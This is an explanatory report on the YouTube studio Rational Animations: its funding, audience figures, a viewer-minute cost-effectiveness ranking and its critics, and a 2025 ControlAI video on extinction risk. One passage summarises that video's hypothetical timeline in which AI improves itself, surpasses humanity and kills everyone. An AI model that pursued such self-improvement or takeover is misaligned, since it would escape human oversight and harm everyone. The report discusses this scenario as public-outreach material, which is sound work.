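Rational Animations gets most of its money from grants, and its largest known funder wanted more people to care about global catastrophes. The channel's funding is fairly easy to trace, but it is harder to tell how many people the 2023 video reached.

### From a couple to a studio

Emanuele Ascani and Michela Biancini, a couple since 2016, founded the channel in February 2021. Ascani presumably posts as Writer, because Writer introduced the channel that spring as a joint project with a girlfriend. The couple wanted to bring ideas from effective altruism and the LessWrong community to a broader audience and organise fundraisers. Writer wrote the scripts, narrated the first videos and did nearly everything else except the animation.

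Writer also invited forum readers to suggest articles worth animating, and the 2023 video adapts one such article. But Writer promised not to push viewers towards the forums if the channel became big, fearing that too many newcomers would spoil them.

The 2021 announcement doesn't mention AI risk. By April 2025 the channel's description, reproduced in vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025), listed a team of about 40 people and a particular focus on AI safety. Its aims included making sure that AI systems "don't cause our extinction". The studio was already moving towards AI safety when the video came out. In June 2023 it posted *Rational Animations is looking for an AI safety scriptwriter*, and it closed applications five weeks before the release.

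The channel was therefore campaigning about the danger its video reported on. Viewers have reason to ask what it might leave out, most obviously LeCun's arguments. But jai had published most of the text as an article in May, so the funders probably had little influence on the argument.

### The grants

The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund made the first known grant in April 2021. The grant covered the animator's equipment and six months' salary, as well as a narrator. Larger sums followed from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, and from the FTX Future Fund, a charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022.

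| Date | Funder | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Open Philanthropy | $285,000, in two grants |
| 2022 | FTX Future Fund | $400,000 |
| May 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,000,000 |
| February 2024 | Open Philanthropy | about $2,980,000, later about $1,495,000 |

Before the 2021 grants, Open Philanthropy invited applications from outreach projects that could enlarge "the community of people motivated to reduce global catastrophic risks". It described the later grants in almost the same way, as help with the cost of animating videos about AI risk and some related topics.

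The Open Philanthropy grant of May 2023 came three months before the video, and its stated purpose fits the video. But neither the funder nor the studio has linked a particular grant to it, and the studio may still have been spending earlier funding.

The 2024 grant came too late to fund the video, and its published amounts differ. Open Philanthropy first announced €2,740,000 over two years. Good Ventures, the foundation behind much of Open Philanthropy's giving, lists the same grant at €1,370,000, exactly half, in *Rational Animations* (2024). It says the amount changed in January 2025 but doesn't explain why.

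The dollar figures differ by exactly $1,485,000, which looks like a rounded estimate for a second instalment. The funder may have cancelled that instalment or replaced it with a new grant. A replacement would make some sense, because the US tax authority had recognised Rational Animations as a nonprofit three months earlier, but this is a guess.

By September 2025 the studio's reported costs had reached $4,395,132. The grants in the table, with the lower figure for 2024, total about $3.2 million, which leaves about $1.2 million from other sources. Advertising can't have supplied much of that, since vidIQ estimated in April 2025 that the channel earned between $454 and $1,400 a month. Since March 2024 the studio has also taken outside commissions, which it announced in *Rational Animations offers animation production and writing*.

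All three of Rational Animations' board members are employees, and two of them are the couple who founded the studio, according to Ascani in *Rational Animations is a 501(c)(3) nonprofit and is looking for board members*. Ascani calls this "not ideal" and wants at least two independent members, who could decide on matters such as the staff's pay.

### What is known about the audience

Neither Writer's forum posts nor the analytics sites that cover the channel give the 2023 video's length, views or likes. Figures for the whole channel are easier to find:

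- 21 April 2025: about 351,000 subscribers and 22.9 million views, according to vidIQ.
- Undated, but evidently between the other two: 450,000 subscribers and 32 million views, according to Ascani.
- 17 August 2026: about 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*.

Ascani's figures are probably the most reliable, because the studio can see its own accounts. OutlierKit's AI-generated analysis contradicts itself in places. It attributes 27% of the channel's views to Shorts, YouTube's format for very short clips, but later states that the channel has no short-form content.

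We can't tell from these totals how many people watched any one video. About 5.5 million of the views (16%) came from a single clip unrelated to AI risk. It shows Conway's Game of Life, a mathematical simulation, and Writer uploaded it years before the channel made animations. The channel was also still gaining about 10,000 views a day in April 2025, a month in which Writer announced no new video. A view count is therefore of little use without a date, because people keep watching old videos.

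The only figures for this video come from LessWrong and the EA Forum. When archivists copied the posts in 2025, Writer's announcement had 58 points and eight comments on LessWrong, and 33 points and no comments on the EA Forum. The LessWrong score was good for the channel, since only four of Writer's next 20 posts there scored higher. Points are votes from forum members, most of whom already knew the subject, so they measure approval among people the video wasn't mainly meant for.

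The comments are even less informative. All eight on LessWrong are in a thread about one reader's idea that a hoax AI attack might scare the world into cooperating on safety. Others objected that hoaxes are dishonest and would turn people against the cause, and several argued about the ending of the comic *Watchmen*, which has a similar plot. Nobody discussed Hinton, Bengio or LeCun. One commenter was already about 95% sure that AI is a real threat to humanity's survival.

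### Measuring reach in viewer-minutes

In September 2025 Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen tried to work out which AI safety channels on YouTube gave donors the most for their money. Their basic unit was the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person. They chose it over the number of views because somebody who watches for half an hour has probably taken in more than somebody who scrolls past after ten seconds.

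They calculated a channel's viewer-minutes by multiplying its views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watched. Some creators sent in their own data. For the others, including Rational Animations, Abramovitch assumed that people watched 33% of each video, based on conversations with creators.

They then multiplied the result by three quality factors:

- **Audience:** how valuable the average viewer is to reach, with a person chosen at random from the whole world counting as 1.
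- **Fidelity:** how well the video conveys an important message, with the average video by Robert Miles, a well-known AI safety YouTuber, counting as 1.
- **Alignment:** how close the message is to the one the donor wants to spread, from −1 for the opposite message to 1 for a perfect match.

Finally, they divided by the cost, including the value of unpaid work, after subtracting the channel's revenue.

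Suppose 100,000 people start a three-minute video, about the time needed to narrate a 500-word script. If they watch 33% of it on average, the total is 100,000 × 3 × 0.33, or 99,000 viewer-minutes. Abramovitch gave Rational Animations' audience a score of 4, so with a fidelity of 0.5 and an alignment of 1, this becomes 198,000 quality-adjusted minutes. If the video cost $50,000, the donor would get about four quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Apart from the 33% and the audience score, the numbers in this example are made up.

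The assumed share of the video that viewers watch matters a great deal for a video this short. Michael Dickens, one of the study's critics, suspected that people watch a larger share of short videos than of long ones. If viewers watched two thirds of this three-minute video, every result in the example would double.

Abramovitch and Chen found that good channels produced 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. For comparison, paying people the world's average wage to watch would buy about ten unadjusted minutes per dollar. Rational Animations came eighth, although it had the most views of any channel in the ranking.

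### Trazzi's objections

Michaël Trazzi, an AI safety video maker whose own channels were in the ranking, thought eighth place was surprisingly low for Rational Animations, given its high production values. He objected in particular to the audience scores of 4 for Rational Animations and 12 for Miles. Abramovitch had asked roughly 50 people to name AI safety YouTubers, and had based Miles's score partly on the fact that they all named him first. Trazzi replied that people may have thought of Miles first because he started earliest and shows his face on screen.

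The scores don't explain Rational Animations' ranking, though Trazzi may be right about them. Abramovitch answered that the studio was also eighth in viewer-minutes per dollar before any quality adjustment. It ranked there mainly because it had spent more than all the others combined. Trazzi mentioned a 12-minute video of which people watched about 40%, but using that share would raise Rational Animations' result by only about a fifth. When Dickens ranked ten channels by views per dollar instead, it came ninth.

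The study's data contained errors. It understated Trazzi's TikTok viewing time by a factor of ten, partly because Abramovitch had estimated it from the number of views. The two also disagreed about costs. Trazzi counted only the four weeks he worked under a grant, at $8,000, while Abramovitch counted 13 weeks at the same rate, or $26,000, because people who start out working unpaid won't do so forever. Abramovitch seems right, as a ranking that ignored unpaid work would favour people who can afford to go without a salary.

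Trazzi's more important objection, made in a separate post, *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), was that viewer-minutes are the wrong measure if donors want people to act. Trazzi proposed also multiplying viewer-minutes by the share of views that lead to an action the video requests, such as writing to a politician. This is closer to what donors care about, but Trazzi admitted it might be short-sighted, since a video can be the first step in a career change that takes years.

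Critics also doubted that every minute is worth the same. Dickens suspected that the hundredth minute a person watches matters far less than the first. Abramovitch thought the decline was small, and pointed out that people rarely act on a clip of under a minute but sometimes do after a long podcast or a book. Both points seem reasonable, because the value of extra minutes depends on the video's purpose. Three minutes is enough to tell people that two Turing Award winners are worried, though not to teach them how AI might escape control, so counting viewer-minutes probably understates the 2023 video's value.

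### The ControlAI video

Rational Animations returned to extinction risk on 2 May 2025 with *What happens if AI just keeps getting smarter?* (2025), made jointly with ControlAI, which campaigns for governments to act on the danger. According to Writer's *RA x ControlAI video* (2025), Arthur Frost wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, adapting a longer text called *The Compendium*.

Unlike jai's script, the new one opens with the CAIS statement and includes a timeline of how the world could get from ChatGPT to AI that kills everyone. In the timeline, AI reaches human level, helps to improve itself and ends up far more intelligent than all of humanity combined. This gives viewers an argument they can examine as well as a list of worried experts.

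The video also asked viewers to act, which makes its effects easier to measure. By September 2025 it had about 1.4 million views. Trazzi compared it with a video in which Siliconversations, a much smaller channel, urged viewers to email their political representatives using a tool made by ControlAI. That video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. Trazzi believed, based on conversations with people at ControlAI and Rational Animations, that their joint video had led to many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been one for every 700 views.

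Trazzi's explanation is that Siliconversations devoted the whole video to asking viewers to send the email, while most videos about AI risk make the request only through a link that viewers can easily ignore. Another possible explanation is that people who follow a small channel are more committed than the wider public that a video with over a million views reaches.

On LessWrong, some readers disliked the request. One commenter on *RA x ControlAI video* feared that viewers would move on to ControlAI's other campaigns and later feel taken advantage of. The commenter accused ControlAI of campaigning against deepfakes mainly to slow down AI, without being open about it. The 2023 video avoided this problem because it didn't ask viewers to do anything, but this also means nobody can count what they did in response.

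Emails are still an imperfect measure of persuasion, since viewers may write without having learned anything new or change their minds without writing. Surveys can measure beliefs more directly. The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that informs the public about such dangers, surveyed people who had seen its media work and reported that an average of 22% changed their minds about whether AI is an existential risk and did not change back.

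A good survey about the 2023 video would instead ask people, before and after watching, whether they think leading AI researchers take the risk of extinction seriously. That question fits jai's main aim, which was to show that the worry isn't fringe. Someone could learn from the video that these researchers take the risk seriously and still agree with LeCun.
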